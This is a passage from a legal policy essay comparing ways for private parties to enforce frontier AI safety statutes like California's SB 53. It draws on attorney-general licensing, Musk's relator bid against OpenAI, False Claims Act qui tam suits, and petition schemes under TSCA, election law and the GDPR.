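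Waiting times vary widely. Each opinion's number appears to give the year and month in which the office received the request, so No. 23-901 would date from September 2023. On that basis, the median wait for the 13 decisions published since the start of 2024 was about four months, and waits ranged from six days to more than a year and a half. San Diego's police union waited about 20 months for permission to sue the city over pensions. Government Watchdogs had also wanted to remove a second director, but that director left the board while the application was pending, so the office rejected that part as moot.

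Such delays would make permission to sue much less useful for frontier AI, where a developer may replace a model within months. But the office has been much quicker lately, deciding all five applications numbered as 2026 requests within about three months. Its latest list shows none pending.

### Permission to sue over charitable assets

California's other licence is less strict, because some people can sue without it. Section 7142 of the California Corporations Code lists who may sue when a corporation misuses assets it holds in charitable trust. The list includes the corporation's directors and officers, people with a contractual or property interest in the assets, and the attorney general. Anyone else needs the attorney general to grant them relator status. Those who can sue without permission must notify the attorney general, who may join the case. In Musk's case, the judge looked to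 a parallel provision, section 5142.

The state's Supreme Court explained the reasons for wider access in *Holt* (1964). A minority of a charity's trustees wanted to sue the majority for diverting its assets, but the attorney general had neither given them permission nor sued. The court let them sue, finding "no rule or policy against supplementing the Attorney General's power". The court worried that members of the public would harass charities with lawsuits, but trustees are few and have a duty to manage the charity's affairs. In a later opinion, quoted by the Nonprofit Law Blog, the court said that the attorney general alone could not "wholly" meet the need for enforcement.

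A frontier AI law could make the same division by letting a small group with a defined connection to the developer sue freely and requiring everyone else to get permission. Choosing the group would be the hard part, because a developer has no close equivalent of a charity's minority trustees, who have both inside knowledge and a legal duty to protect the organisation's purpose. Employees have the knowledge, but few would want to sue their employer under their own names.

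### Musk's application

Musk co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, gave it about $38 million and left its board in 2018. In August 2024 he sued the company, Altman and others in federal court, accusing them of turning a charity into a profit-making business. He and Shivon Zilis, who had served on OpenAI's board while working for Musk, also applied to Bonta's office for relator status. This would have let them sue on behalf of the people of California instead of relying on Musk's position as a donor.

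The office refused Musk's request on 14 April 2025, in a letter signed by Caitlin Noble, a supervising deputy attorney general. She wrote that the request did not serve the overall public interest of Californians, according to MLex's *California AG refuses Musk requests to sue Altman, OpenAI* (2025). She also wrote that it appeared "Musk seeks the charitable assets for his own use", whereas a relator generally "has no personal stake in the relief sought".

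Musk's lawyers told the federal judge that the decision was not final and that they might challenge it in state court (MLex, *Musk may seek state judicial review of California AG's choice*, 2025). They also asked the attorney general's office to reconsider. By June, Noble had replied that there was "no statutory basis for reconsideration" and that she was answering only as a courtesy (MLex, *Musk won't get do-over on California AG joining suit against OpenAI*, 2025).

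Despite the refusal, Bonta still scrutinised OpenAI himself. Meta, another competitor, had asked him in December 2024 to stop the company's conversion to a for-profit, according to The Markup (2025). A group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned him about it five days before the refusal, and OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) disputed their account. Bonta and Delaware's attorney general reviewed the restructuring for more than a year, by OpenAI's account, and negotiated changes that kept the nonprofit in control. They approved the result in October 2025. A suit by Musk in the state's name could have disrupted those negotiations. But anyone who thought the changes were too weak had no right to sue in the state's name to challenge the agreement.

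Musk continued with his own case. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the claims he had brought on the nonprofit's behalf because he lacked standing, a sufficient stake in the matter to sue. Relator status was meant to get around this problem. But she allowed him to pursue other claims as a donor, without the attorney general's permission, and confirmed this in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026).

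The order also describes private notes from 2017 that OpenAI had to hand over to Musk's lawyers. In them, co-founder Greg Brockman wrote that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit" from Musk, and elsewhere that "it would be nice to be making the billions". The public might never have seen those notes if Musk had needed the attorney general's permission for the whole case.

Musk's demands gave some support to Noble's suspicion. In January 2026 he asked for the nonprofit to pay him personally more than $100 billion, according to OpenAI's *Response to Musk's Amended Notice of Remedies* (2026). Three weeks before the trial he dropped that demand and asked for the money to go to the charity instead. His lawyer, Marc Toberoff, said that returning money to the charity had always been the essence of the case. As his opponent, OpenAI had reason to stress the change, but it quoted his lawyers'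 filings at length.

On 18 May 2026, a jury found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing (Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026)). The jury was only advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed the claims (OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026)). Nobody ruled on whether OpenAI had broken its duties as a charity. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California (the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*), though the judge had suggested that an appeal would be difficult.

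### Keeping rivals out

Bonta's office stopped Musk, a competitor, from suing on the state's behalf, but he could still sue in his own name because he had been a donor. A rival who wanted to enforce SB 53 would have no such alternative, so a refusal would prevent the suit. A licence requirement would therefore be a much stronger filter for frontier AI claims, good and bad, than it was in Musk's case.

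The rule about personal stakes is also looser than Noble's letter suggests. In 2023 the same office let Shakir Khan, a former member of Lodi's city council, bring a quo warranto suit to reclaim his own seat. The difference may be that Khan's interest aligned with the public's, since both depended on who lawfully held the seat. If Musk had won the remedy he sought in January 2026, the charity would have lost billions. For frontier AI, the equivalent question is whether the remedy the applicant seeks would make the developer safer. A competitor that asks a court to make OpenAI publish its missing risk ratings might deserve permission, while one that asks for a six-month halt to sales probably has motives other than safety.

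An outright ban on applications from competitors would be simpler to administer, but a company could easily evade it by paying a nonprofit to apply in its place. Any ban must therefore require applicants to disclose their funding.

### A permission clause for frontier AI

In outline, a clause for a statute like SB 53 might read as follows. The time limits are only illustrative.

1. A nonprofit organisation, an independent researcher, or a current or former employee of a frontier developer may apply to the Attorney General for permission to sue over a violation of this Act in the name of the People. A competing developer may not apply. Every applicant must disclose who is paying for the case.
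2. The applicant must submit a proposed complaint and sworn evidence. The developer has 15 days to respond. The time limit for suing stops running until the Attorney General decides.
3. The Attorney General must decide within 60 days whether the complaint raises a substantial issue and whether a suit would serve the public interest. The Attorney General may permit some claims and refuse others.
4. The Attorney General must publish written reasons, leaving out trade secrets and information that would endanger security.
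5. The applicant pays for the case. If the applicant wins, the developer must pay the applicant's reasonable legal fees, which the court may increase to reflect the risk of losing. All penalties go to the state.
6. No settlement takes effect, and no money may pass from the developer to the applicant or the applicant's lawyers, until the Attorney General and the court approve.
7. The Attorney General may take over, narrow or end the case at any time, giving reasons.

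Without the pause in the time limit, a good claim could expire while the attorney general decides. California deals with this risk in quo warranto by sometimes letting an applicant file the complaint immediately and then wait for the decision. There is also some precedent for 60 days. The California Court of Appeal (2021) held a charity case open for that long so that the attorney general could consider granting relator status to a former director who, the court ruled, had lost her right to sue. The state's Supreme Court later ruled that she had not lost it.

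Partial permission would let the attorney general separate the serious claims from the technical ones in a complaint like the Midas Project's second.

The funding rule is the weakest part of the draft. Unless courts raise fee awards enough to cover losing cases too, donors will have to make up the difference, and only well-funded groups will apply. Rule 6 deals with nuisance settlements more directly, because a lawyer has no reason to bring a weak case for a quick payment if the attorney general and a judge will both examine the payment.

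Requiring written reasons could conflict with the practice in Bonta's office of not confirming or denying investigations, because the best reason for refusing permission will often be that the office is investigating the matter itself. The statute could let the attorney general give that reason to a judge in private and obtain one extension. After that, the office would have to sue, grant permission or explain its refusal publicly.

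### Would an official who won't sue let others sue?

The obvious objection is that an attorney general who will not sue a developer will not let anyone else sue either, so a licence would only add paperwork.

Whether this is right depends on why the official won't sue. A shortage of lawyers and money is a good reason not to bring a case, but a poor reason to stop someone else from paying for one. Each of the two quo warranto opinions described above names one lawyer besides Bonta, compared with eight in the complaint against OpenAI. According to the 1990 guidelines, the office rarely started quo warranto suits itself, and private parties brought most of them with its consent. Together with the 17 grants since 2023, this is fairly good evidence that an office can be unwilling to spend its own resources on a kind of case but still willing to let others bring it.

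However, the defendants in those cases were mostly school trustees, water district directors and council members. They do not employ thousands of Californians or lobby the governor, and a loss against one of them would not set a precedent for a whole industry. If the office permitted a suit against OpenAI or Anthropic, it would also have to check the relator's filings, perhaps for years, and it would share the blame if a badly argued case produced a ruling that weakened SB 53. Musk's application is the closest test so far, and it failed, but his personal stake and the state's own negotiations make it a poor guide to how a disinterested watchdog's application would fare.

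The reply about cost has little force when the reason for not suing is political. An attorney general who wants to protect a local company can refuse permission as easily as he can decline to sue. Still, granting permission may be politically easier than suing, because he doesn't have to take a side. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI itself called the wording of its framework "ambiguous". Under the quo warranto test, that would be strong evidence of a substantial issue. Bonta could have said that a judge should settle what the framework meant, without accusing OpenAI of anything.

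A refusal is also harder to hide than inaction, provided the attorney general must give an answer. The draft clause sets a deadline but does not say what happens if the attorney general misses it. If silence counts as a refusal, a reluctant attorney general can block a case without defending the decision. A legislature could instead treat silence as permission, which would bring the design close to a veto. An attorney general who wanted to shield a developer would then have to sign a refusal and publish the reasons. However, an overworked office might miss the deadline and let weak suits go ahead in the state's name.

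## Suits the attorney general can take over or dismiss

The federal False Claims Act of 1863 is the leading American example of a veto design. It punishes people who knowingly cheat the federal government out of money, for example by billing Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, for treatment that nobody received. A private person who knows of such a fraud can sue in the government's name for the money it is owed and keep a share. This is called a qui tam suit, and the person who brings it is called a relator. The Justice Department can take over the case or have it dismissed, but if it does neither, the relator carries on alone.

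### From sealed complaint to judgment

The relator files the complaint under seal, hidden from the public, and gives the government a copy with the supporting evidence. The seal lasts at least 60 days, and a court can extend it for good cause. During that time, the Justice Department investigates and decides whether to join, as the Eleventh Circuit explained in *Clarissa Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates, LLC* (2026). If the department joins, it takes primary responsibility for the case. If it declines, the relator can continue without it.

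A losing defendant owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each violation. The relator gets 15 to 25% of the proceeds if the government joined the suit and 25 to 30% if it did not (Ormerod 2022, *Privacy Qui Tam*). If a clinic overcharged Medicare by $10 million, the damages would be $30 million, and a relator who won without the government would collect at least $7.5 million.

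The government can also seek to dismiss a suit it first declined to join. Jesse Polansky, a doctor, accused a company of helping hospitals overcharge Medicare. The Justice Department declined to join his suit, then concluded years later that it would cost the government more than it was worth, and asked the court to end it over Polansky's objection. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled that the department can seek dismissal in such cases if it joins the suit first. After the seal period, it needs good cause to join. Once it has joined, judges must show the government "substantial deference" and grant the dismissal in "all but the most exceptional cases".

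Relators have less freedom to end a case. Under Delaware's False Claims and Reporting Act, modelled on the federal Act, a relator cannot drop a suit without the state's written consent. This requirement guards against the side deals that worried Landes and Posner.

### What relators recover

Relators filed 1,297 suits in the year to September 2025, the most ever in a single year, according to the Department of Justice's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. Relators' suits, including ones filed in earlier years, accounted for $5.3 billion of that year's record total of more than $6.8 billion in settlements and judgments. The table, from the department's *Fraud Statistics*, divides the money by whether the government joined the suit.

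| Fiscal year | Government joined | Government declined |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2023 | $2.03 billion | $0.50 billion |
| 2024 | $2.32 billion | $0.31 billion |
| 2025 | $3.05 billion | $2.29 billion |
| 1987–2025 | $53.1 billion | $7.9 billion |

Cases the government declined to join did unusually well in 2025, mostly because of one jury verdict against Janssen, a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary, over its marketing of HIV drugs. The National Law Review's *The Third Circuit Joins the FCA Constitutionality Debate* (2026) puts the verdict at $1.64 billion. It is under appeal, and the government has not collected any of the money, according to the Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance*. Without the verdict, declined cases would have brought in about $650 million.

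In 2025, relators' awards were 6% of the total from their suits, well under the 15% minimum. Much of the reason is probably that the total includes unpaid verdicts, while the department calculates awards on money it has collected. Since 1987, relators have received about 16% of the total.

The number of suits has doubled since 2019, when relators filed 641. Almost none of the growth came from health care or defence, the traditional subjects of these cases. Suits in all other areas rose from 149 to 798, while health care suits rose from 451 to 458. A likely cause is a newer kind of relator who never worked for the defendant but searches public data, such as lists of companies that received pandemic loans, for signs of fraud. The department's figures do not separate these outsiders from insiders, so readers cannot tell from the figures how much of the rise comes from outsiders or whether their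 suits succeed less often.

A frontier AI law would attract the same kind of relator, since outsiders can find some violations by comparing published documents, as the Midas Project did.

### How well the Justice Department screens cases

Cases that the Justice Department joined have produced 87% of the money from relators' suits since 1987, although it joins only a minority of them. Some of that gap must come from the joining itself rather than from good screening, because a defendant facing the department has more reason to settle than one facing a single former employee. Engstrom did find that the department has some skill in choosing cases, but also that it is less likely to join suits against the largest companies. That is a worry for frontier AI, because every defendant would be large.

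The department's record on dismissal is weaker. Engstrom reported in 2013 that it rarely used the power. In January 2018 the head of its fraud section told its lawyers to consider dismissal more often, and they have since done so, though still in a small share of cases.

The Janssen case shows what can happen when the government leaves a doubtful case alone. The relators sued in 2012, and the case went to trial after the department neither took it over nor had it dismissed. In August 2025, after the verdict, the department told the appeals court that the trial judge had made several legal errors and that the case should be reconsidered, according to Law360's *Jessica Penelow, et al v. Janssen Products LP*. If the department disagreed with the legal theory, it could have said so or ended the case years earlier, before the parties paid for a trial. Its criticism doesn't prove that the suit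 lacked merit.

An attorney general who stayed out of the first SB 53 case would run a similar risk, because the ruling could set a precedent for the whole statute.

### Proposals to go beyond fraud

*The New Qui Tam* (Gilles and Friedman, 2020) proposed using relators to enforce state labour and consumer laws. It argued that the federal government had lost interest in enforcing such laws and that companies had blocked class actions with contract clauses that send each worker or customer to private arbitration alone. State enforcers lacked the staff to fill the gap.

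Under the proposal, anyone who knows of a violation, whether or not it harmed them, can give the state 60 days' notice and then sue for civil penalties in the state's name. The attorney general can take over the case, direct the main decisions and approve any settlement. The person who sued, called the relator, receives part of the penalties, and their lawyer can claim fees.

California had already tried something similar with its Private Attorneys General Act of 2004, which lets employees sue on the state's behalf for penalties under the Labor Code. The legislature passed it because understaffed agencies were letting employers break the law "with impunity". Only employees who have suffered a violation themselves can sue, and they keep control of the case. Gilles and Friedman think both features are mistakes because they make the suit look like a private class action, and because injured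 employees have usually signed arbitration agreements, while a union or consumer group has not.

Ormerod applied the idea to privacy law. The Federal Trade Commission, the main federal privacy regulator, averages about ten privacy cases a year. In 2021 it brought six new privacy or cybersecurity cases, three of which accused a company of breaking its own privacy policy. Ormerod thinks a regulator achieves too little if it does little more than hold a few companies to their promises. SB 53 consists largely of such promises, and the state has not yet enforced any of them.

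Ormerod would let any person acting in the public interest sue as a "relator". The government would have 60 days to decide whether to take over the case, and would need good cause to step in later. If it took over, the relator would leave the case and could not contest a dismissal or settlement, though a judge could review a settlement. A company that lost would surrender the profits from its violation instead of paying a fixed penalty. Because those profits could be huge, Ormerod suggests that relators who only file a complaint might get less than 15% of them.

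Ormerod concedes that a government friendly to the industry could take over a good case and settle it for almost nothing, and suggests passing the same law at both state and federal level so that if one government suppresses a claim, a relator can sue under another's law. Frontier AI statutes in California, New York and Illinois could work this way if all three allowed relators. This would somewhat reduce the consistency that supporters of a single enforcer value.

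### A relator's suit against a frontier developer

When a developer skips a risk assessment, the state usually loses no money. With no damages to triple, the relator would be suing only for the civil penalty.

In a fraud case, the government has a claim for its own loss, and the Supreme Court held in 2000 that the False Claims Act in effect assigns part of that claim to the relator. A state that has lost nothing has no such claim to assign. Gilles and Friedman therefore treat the relator as the state's agent, much like a lawyer hired by the attorney general. An agent has to follow instructions, so the attorney general must have the final word on dismissal and settlement. That control matters most if the case reaches federal court, where standing rules are stricter.

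States have allowed suits of this kind before, including under California's labour law. California and Illinois also let private parties sue in the state's name over fraud against private insurers, where the insurer bears the direct loss.

A frontier developer could face an ordinary fraud claim under existing law in one situation. Twenty-nine states and the District of Columbia have their own versions of the False Claims Act. If a state agency bought access to a model under a contract requiring compliance with the developer's safety framework, and the developer knowingly billed the agency while violating that framework, a relator might argue that the bills were false. The relator would have to show that the promise to comply mattered to the agency's decision to pay.

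**The relator's reward would be small.** At SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation, a 30% share is $300,000, probably less than a senior researcher at a frontier developer earns in a year. That would give an insider little reason to risk a career, but it could be enough for a watchdog's lawyer. A strong suit might cost $250,000 and have a 60% chance of winning $1 million. If the developer must repay those costs when it loses, the relator's side would gain $80,000 on average.

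Giving the state a share of the proceeds also makes nuisance settlements less attractive. If a developer would pay $200,000 to escape a weak suit that cost $50,000 to file, an ordinary plaintiff would gain $150,000. A relator who had to give the state 70% of the payment would gain only $10,000. The attorney general would still need to inspect each settlement, since the parties could disguise most of the payment as lawyers' fees.

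The bigger danger is that the reward depends on how many violations a court counts, regardless of how serious they are. If a court counted OpenAI's missing risk ratings as three violations, one for each model, the relator could receive up to $900,000; if it counted twelve, $3.6 million. Relators would have an incentive to split one omission into many, and a missing heading would be worth as much as a missing assessment of loss of control. The statute could address this by letting the attorney general dismiss some claims and leave the rest, or by tying the penalty more closely to how dangerous the violation is. Ormerod's alternative, surrender of profits, would be a poor fit because a court would struggle to work out what a developer earned by leaving out a rating, and a developer still losing money would argue that it had no profits to surrender.

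**Deciding who may be a relator is harder for frontier AI laws than in fraud cases.** Gilles and Friedman suggest that states might allow only suits based on information that is not public. This would bar people who file after reading a newspaper, but it would also have barred both of the Midas Project's complaints. Ormerod suggests that states could exclude anyone who has a contract with the defendant, to avoid disputes over arbitration. For frontier AI, that would rule out the developer's employees and everyone who has accepted its chatbot's terms of service.

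A better rule might allow suits based on public information but pay less for them. An employee who revealed that a safety test never took place could receive the full share, while a group that found a contradiction between two public documents could receive little more than its legal costs.

The seal would help in the employee's case because the attorney general could issue subpoenas while the complaint was still secret, combining the relator's knowledge with the state's power to demand documents. Under California's quo warranto procedure, by contrast, the proposed defendant receives the application at the start. A watchdog relying on public documents would gain little from secrecy and could not discuss its lawsuit while the seal lasted. Because delay is so harmful with frontier AI, the law should allow at most one extension of the seal.

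The main advantage over a licence is that the relator's case goes forward if the attorney general does nothing. An attorney general who wants to protect a developer has to go to court to end the case. If state judges deferred as much as *Polansky* requires, that attempt would nearly always succeed, but the decision would be public, whereas the Midas Project's first complaint was met with silence.

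The same rule lets weak suits proceed when the attorney general's office is too busy or, as Engstrom's account suggests, too cautious to end them. The office should be able to read every complaint because it would have only a few developers to watch, whereas the Justice Department can hardly do so with 1,297 complaints a year.

### Do relators exercise executive power?

Opponents of qui tam suits argue that enforcing the law is the executive's job, and that Congress cannot give it to private people whom the president did not choose and cannot fire. In September 2024 Judge Kathryn Mizelle, a federal trial judge in Florida, became the only judge to strike down the Act's relator provisions on constitutional grounds. She dismissed a suit by Clarissa Zafirov, a doctor who had accused her employer and related companies of giving Medicare false diagnoses to obtain higher payments. Judge Mizelle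 wrote, in a passage quoted by Morrison Foerster (2026), that the Act lets "unaccountable, unsworn, private actors" exercise core executive power.

Her ruling rested on the Appointments Clause in Article II of the Constitution, which requires the president to appoint officers of the United States, apart from some lower-ranking ones. An officer is someone who exercises significant federal authority and holds a continuing position. On 1 September 2026 the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida and two neighbouring states, reversed her because relators hold no continuing position. It compared them to a surgeon who was paid for each examination of a federal pension applicant. The Supreme Court had held in 1879 that the surgeon was not an officer. A relator likewise works on one case, receives at most one award, and has no successor.

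The Eleventh Circuit did not decide whether relators exercise significant authority. It also sent back to Judge Mizelle the arguments that the president cannot "take care" that the laws are faithfully executed without enough control over relators, and that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone. These arguments are more central to the objection because they do not depend on whether being a relator counts as a job.

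Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause* described where the other cases stood in September 2026. The Third Circuit had heard the Janssen appeal, which raises the same arguments, but then referred it to mediation. A Texas case was pending in the Fifth Circuit, where two judges had questioned that court's 2001 ruling in favour of relators. The Supreme Court declined to take up the issue in May. Three of its justices have said there are substantial arguments against qui tam suits, but the Court needs four votes to accept a case.

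Defenders reply that these suits have a long history. Ormerod notes that English relators were suing in the thirteenth century and that the First Congress passed many qui tam laws soon after the Constitution took effect. It would be strange for the founding generation to ban these suits in the Constitution and then immediately authorise them. The relators in the Janssen case also cite the Act's own "unbroken 162-year history". The early laws did not persuade Judge Mizelle. Old practice is better evidence that people accepted these suits than that anyone had considered the objection to them. Even so, every federal appeals court to rule on the Appointments Clause question has sided with relators.

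These arguments would favour giving the executive a strong veto in a federal frontier AI law, since a president who can end any relator's suit still controls enforcement. That is largely why Ormerod's federal version gives relators so little say once the government steps in. A strong veto makes the law safer from legal challenge but weakens its protection against a captured government.

However, Article II limits Congress and does not govern how states divide their own executive power. Ormerod thinks states may therefore be able to let a relator keep a case permanently once the government has declined it. The argument about presidential control also applies poorly to a state like California, which already divides executive power by electing its attorney general separately from the governor.

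State constitutions have their own separation-of-powers rules, under which an attorney general could argue that a relator usurps the office's authority. In 2022, California's Court of Appeal rejected a separation-of-powers challenge to the state's private enforcement law for labour violations. Employees control those suits more fully than relators would under Gilles and Friedman's proposal, so a frontier AI law that gives the attorney general a real veto should be easier to defend in California. New York and Illinois also let relators sue over fraud against the state, but their courts could distinguish recovering the state's money from punishing a company that took none.

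## Petitions that can end in court

A petition leaves the decision to sue with the state but requires the state to answer. The petitioner gets no share of any penalty and, under most laws of this kind, never faces the company in court. If the official stays silent or gives a bad reason, the petitioner can sue the official.

### Why officials can usually stay silent

American courts seldom review a decision not to enforce a law. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners facing execution by lethal injection had asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of drugs it had never approved for that purpose. The agency refused, and the Supreme Court held that judges should presume they cannot review such refusals. It reasoned that judges are badly placed to weigh the evidence, the budget and everything else the agency could be doing, and that an agency that declines to act is not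 using force against anyone. But courts can review a refusal if the legislature has told the agency how to choose its cases.

*Heckler* covers federal agencies, and state courts generally treat an attorney general's choice of cases much the same way. A California judge can order an official to perform a statutory duty, but SB 53 imposes no duty to answer complaints like the Midas Project's.

A duty to answer a petition is weak without a fixed deadline. Federal agencies must respond to petitions for new rules within a reasonable time. The Federal Election Commission received one such petition in August 2019. According to the commission, a court ruled in January 2026, more than six years later, that its failure to respond was unlawful.

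Four statutes go further.

| Law | Time to answer | What the court decides | What a successful petitioner gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Toxic Substances Control Act, section 21 | 90 days | Whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk, considered afresh | An order to start making a rule |
| US Federal Election Campaign Act | 120 days | Whether a dismissal or delay was contrary to law | 30 days for the commission to comply, then a right to sue the alleged violator |
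| EU General Data Protection Regulation, Articles 77 and 78 | Three months for a progress report or outcome | Whether the regulator handled the complaint and decided it correctly | An order to handle the complaint or decide it again |
| Canadian Environmental Protection Act, 1999 | Progress reports every 90 days | Whether the official response was too slow or unreasonable, and whether the defendant broke the law | An order against the offender, without damages |

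### Toxic chemicals

Under section 21, anyone may petition the Environmental Protection Agency to restrict a chemical or to require testing or reporting. The petition must state the facts that make the action necessary. If the agency refuses, it must publish its reasons in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and the petitioner then has 60 days to sue. When the petition asks for a new rule, the judge hears the evidence afresh, without deferring to the agency, and the petitioner must show that the chemical more likely than not poses an unreasonable risk.

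EPA's *TSCA Section 21* lists 41 petitions since September 2007. The agency granted seven at least in part, including one it had first refused, and denied 26. Petitioners withdrew five, and three had some other outcome or none yet. The agency granted about one in five of the petitions it decided.

Some of those successes achieved little or took years to produce a result. In 2010 the agency agreed to make companies submit safety studies on cadmium in consumer products. It issued the rule in December 2012 and withdrew it the same month because companies were confused about its scope. In 2009 it agreed to revisit its limits on lead dust in homes, but it set new ones only in 2019, after an appeals court ordered it to act. Some refusals were also reversed. The agency denied two petitions for better reporting on asbestos, one from health groups and one from the attorneys general of 14 states and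 the District of Columbia. The petitioners sued, a judge ruled for them in 2020, and the agency issued a reporting rule in 2023.

The best-known case concerns fluoride, which many American towns add to drinking water to protect teeth. Food & Water Watch and other groups petitioned for a ban in November 2016 and sued after the agency refused. Judge Edward Chen held a trial in 2020 but put the case on hold before ruling, to wait for new research that included a government review of fluoride's effects on the brain. He held a second trial in 2024. That September he found that fluoride at 0.7 milligrams per litre, the level the government recommends, posed an unreasonable risk. He ordered the agency to respond but let it decide how.

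In May 2026 the Ninth Circuit threw out his decision. Its ruling, attached to Food & Water Watch's *Application for an Extension of Time to File a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), faulted Chen for taking over the case by insisting on more evidence when both sides had asked him to decide on the evidence from the first trial. He must now rule on the first trial's evidence alone and reconsider whether the plaintiffs have standing. According to Mondaq's *Trump EPA Seeks Reversal of Ruling That Typical Levels of Drinking Water*, the agency argues that they do not, because the water of the only plaintiff who matters for standing already contains natural fluoride. The appeals court did not address the science, according to E&E News' *Court overturns landmark fluoride ruling, sides with EPA*. In August the plaintiffs asked for more time to seek Supreme Court review.

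Ten years after the petition, nobody knows whether it will succeed. Fresh review gives a petitioner the best chance of overcoming an agency that doesn't want to act, but it is slow and requires the judge to do the work of a scientific regulator. A frontier developer might release a dozen models in the time this case has taken. Judges would find it easier to decide whether a developer had followed its own safety framework, since that often depends on a few documents.

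### Election law

The election statute is closer to what a frontier AI law would need, because its petitions accuse a particular organisation of breaking the law. Anyone may send a sworn complaint to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). The commission has six members, no more than three from one party, and needs four votes to open an investigation. *Giffords v. Federal Election Commission* (Wilkins, 2026) explains that a complainant can sue the commission if it takes no action within 120 days, and can sue the alleged violator directly if the commission then disobeys the court. Complainants can also challenge a dismissal.

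Giffords, a group that campaigns against gun violence, has been through all of these steps. In 2018 it helped to file four complaints against two organisations tied to the National Rifle Association (NRA). It sued the commission in April 2019, after eight months without a response. For 16 months in 2019 and 2020 the commission had too few members to decide anything. In February 2021 three members voted to proceed and two did not, but four votes were required. A motion to close the file also failed. That September a judge ruled that the commission had failed to act and gave it 30 days to decide. The commission missed that deadline, and Giffords sued the NRA organisations in November.

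The judge apparently did not know about the February votes. Election law keeps open cases confidential, and NRA (2026) complained that the court had authorised the suit without learning that the commission had already acted. NRA (2025) argued that a deadlocked vote is still an act. A 2024 decision of the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court that hears most of these cases, supports this argument. The Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog, had won the right to sue a political group because the commission seemed to have ignored a court order, according to Justia's *Campaign Legal Center v. 45Committee, Inc* (2024). But the commission had voted and deadlocked, and the appeals court held that this was enough to block the private suit.

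The NRA could not use that argument to undo Giffords's victory, because the D.C. Circuit dismissed its appeal in September 2026. The NRA had never properly become a party to the case between Giffords and the commission. By then, about eight years after the first complaints, the two sides had spent much of their effort on whether Giffords was allowed to sue.

Complainants have a different problem when the commission does close a case, because the D.C. Circuit has held that courts cannot review a dismissal that rests on prosecutorial discretion, an official's freedom to decide which cases are worth pursuing. In a dissent quoted by CREW (2021), the watchdog that lost the case, Judge Patricia Millett objected that commissioners could now shield a long legal analysis from review by adding a "cursory reference" to discretion at the end. Judge Neomi Rao, writing for four judges when the D.C. Circuit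 (2022) refused to rehear the case, answered that enforcement discretion belongs to the executive and that courts should not review it.

The rule has the odd effect of shielding officials from court review when they say they are too busy to act, but not when they give a legal reason. In one case described by the FEC, a group called End Citizens United filed two complaints about Senator Rick Scott's campaign and an allied political committee. The commissioners who blocked the first complaint cited the cost of investigating and a backlog, and the court would not review their decision. They blocked the second because they thought nobody had broken the law, so the court examined their reasoning and upheld it. The full D.C. Circuit set the court's ruling aside in October 2024 and agreed to rehear the case, but had not decided it by August 2026.

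Complainants sometimes win. Campaign Legal Center's *CLC v. FEC (Last Best Place PAC)* (2025) reports that in June 2025 a judge found the FEC had arbitrarily dismissed a complaint about a political committee's disclosures, and gave the commission 30 days to comply. By then, however, the commission could not vote on anything.

### A commission without a quorum

The FEC lost its quorum in the spring of 2025, after resignations and President Trump's dismissal of one commissioner. By December 2026 it had two members and a backlog of more than 300 cases. Nearly a third of those cases were close to the five-year limit for seeking penalties, according to *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* (Greenwood, 2026). *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* (Greenwood, 2026) reported on 7 December that the Senate was expected to confirm two more members that day.

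A private suit is most useful when the agency cannot act on a complaint. CREW's *There's a silver lining to a paralyzed FEC* points out that the Federal Election Commission needs four votes to investigate and four to defend itself in court. A commission without four votes to act therefore cannot contest a lawsuit over its failure to act, and the complainant may soon be free to sue the alleged violator.

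The same gap helps bad complaints. According to the FEC (2026), Peter Bernegger filed one in December 2025 and sued over the commission's inaction five weeks later, although the commission had 120 days to respond. In its *Notice of Lack of Quorum* (2026), the FEC told the court that it could not defend the case and that he had filed four other suits like it. A judge can still reject a premature claim that nobody contests, but has to spot the defect without the defendant's help.

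An attorney general's office has one head, so it can't deadlock, and a vacancy rarely lasts long. But the office can still have too few lawyers to meet a deadline. A statute could allow one extension in that case, but if it allowed any number, the office could delay indefinitely.

### Data protection in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets people complain to a national regulator for free if they think somebody has misused their personal data. Nonprofits can act for them. The regulator must investigate each complaint as far as is appropriate.

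In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held in C-26/22 that national courts must fully review a regulator's decision on a complaint, on the facts as well as the law. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that kept records of people's release from their debts after bankruptcy for three years, although the public register deleted them after six months. Two people complained to the regulator in the state of Hesse, which rejected their complaints. The Court rejected the regulator's argument that a complaint was like a petition to a parliament, so that a court could check only whether the regulator had looked into the matter and replied.

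In September 2024, the same court ruled in C-768/21 that a regulator need not punish every violation. An employee of a savings bank had looked at a customer's data without permission. The bank disciplined her, and she confirmed in writing that she had neither copied the data nor passed it on. The customer wanted the regulator to fine the bank. The court held that, in exceptional cases, a regulator may take no corrective measure if the company has already dealt with the problem and made sure it will not recur. Together, the rulings mean that courts check closely whether a violation occurred but give regulators some freedom in how they respond.

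The results have been modest. The advocacy group noyb, which has filed hundreds of complaints, calculated from regulators' figures that about 1.3% of cases between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine. That rate makes the results look worse than they are, because many complaints are unfounded and others end with the company deleting the data or changing its practices. But big cases have been slow. noyb complained about Facebook and Instagram in May 2018, and Ireland's regulator fined their owner, Meta, €390 million in January 2023, after a board of European regulators overruled the Irish regulator on the main legal question. Many large technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, much as several of the largest AI developers have their headquarters in California.

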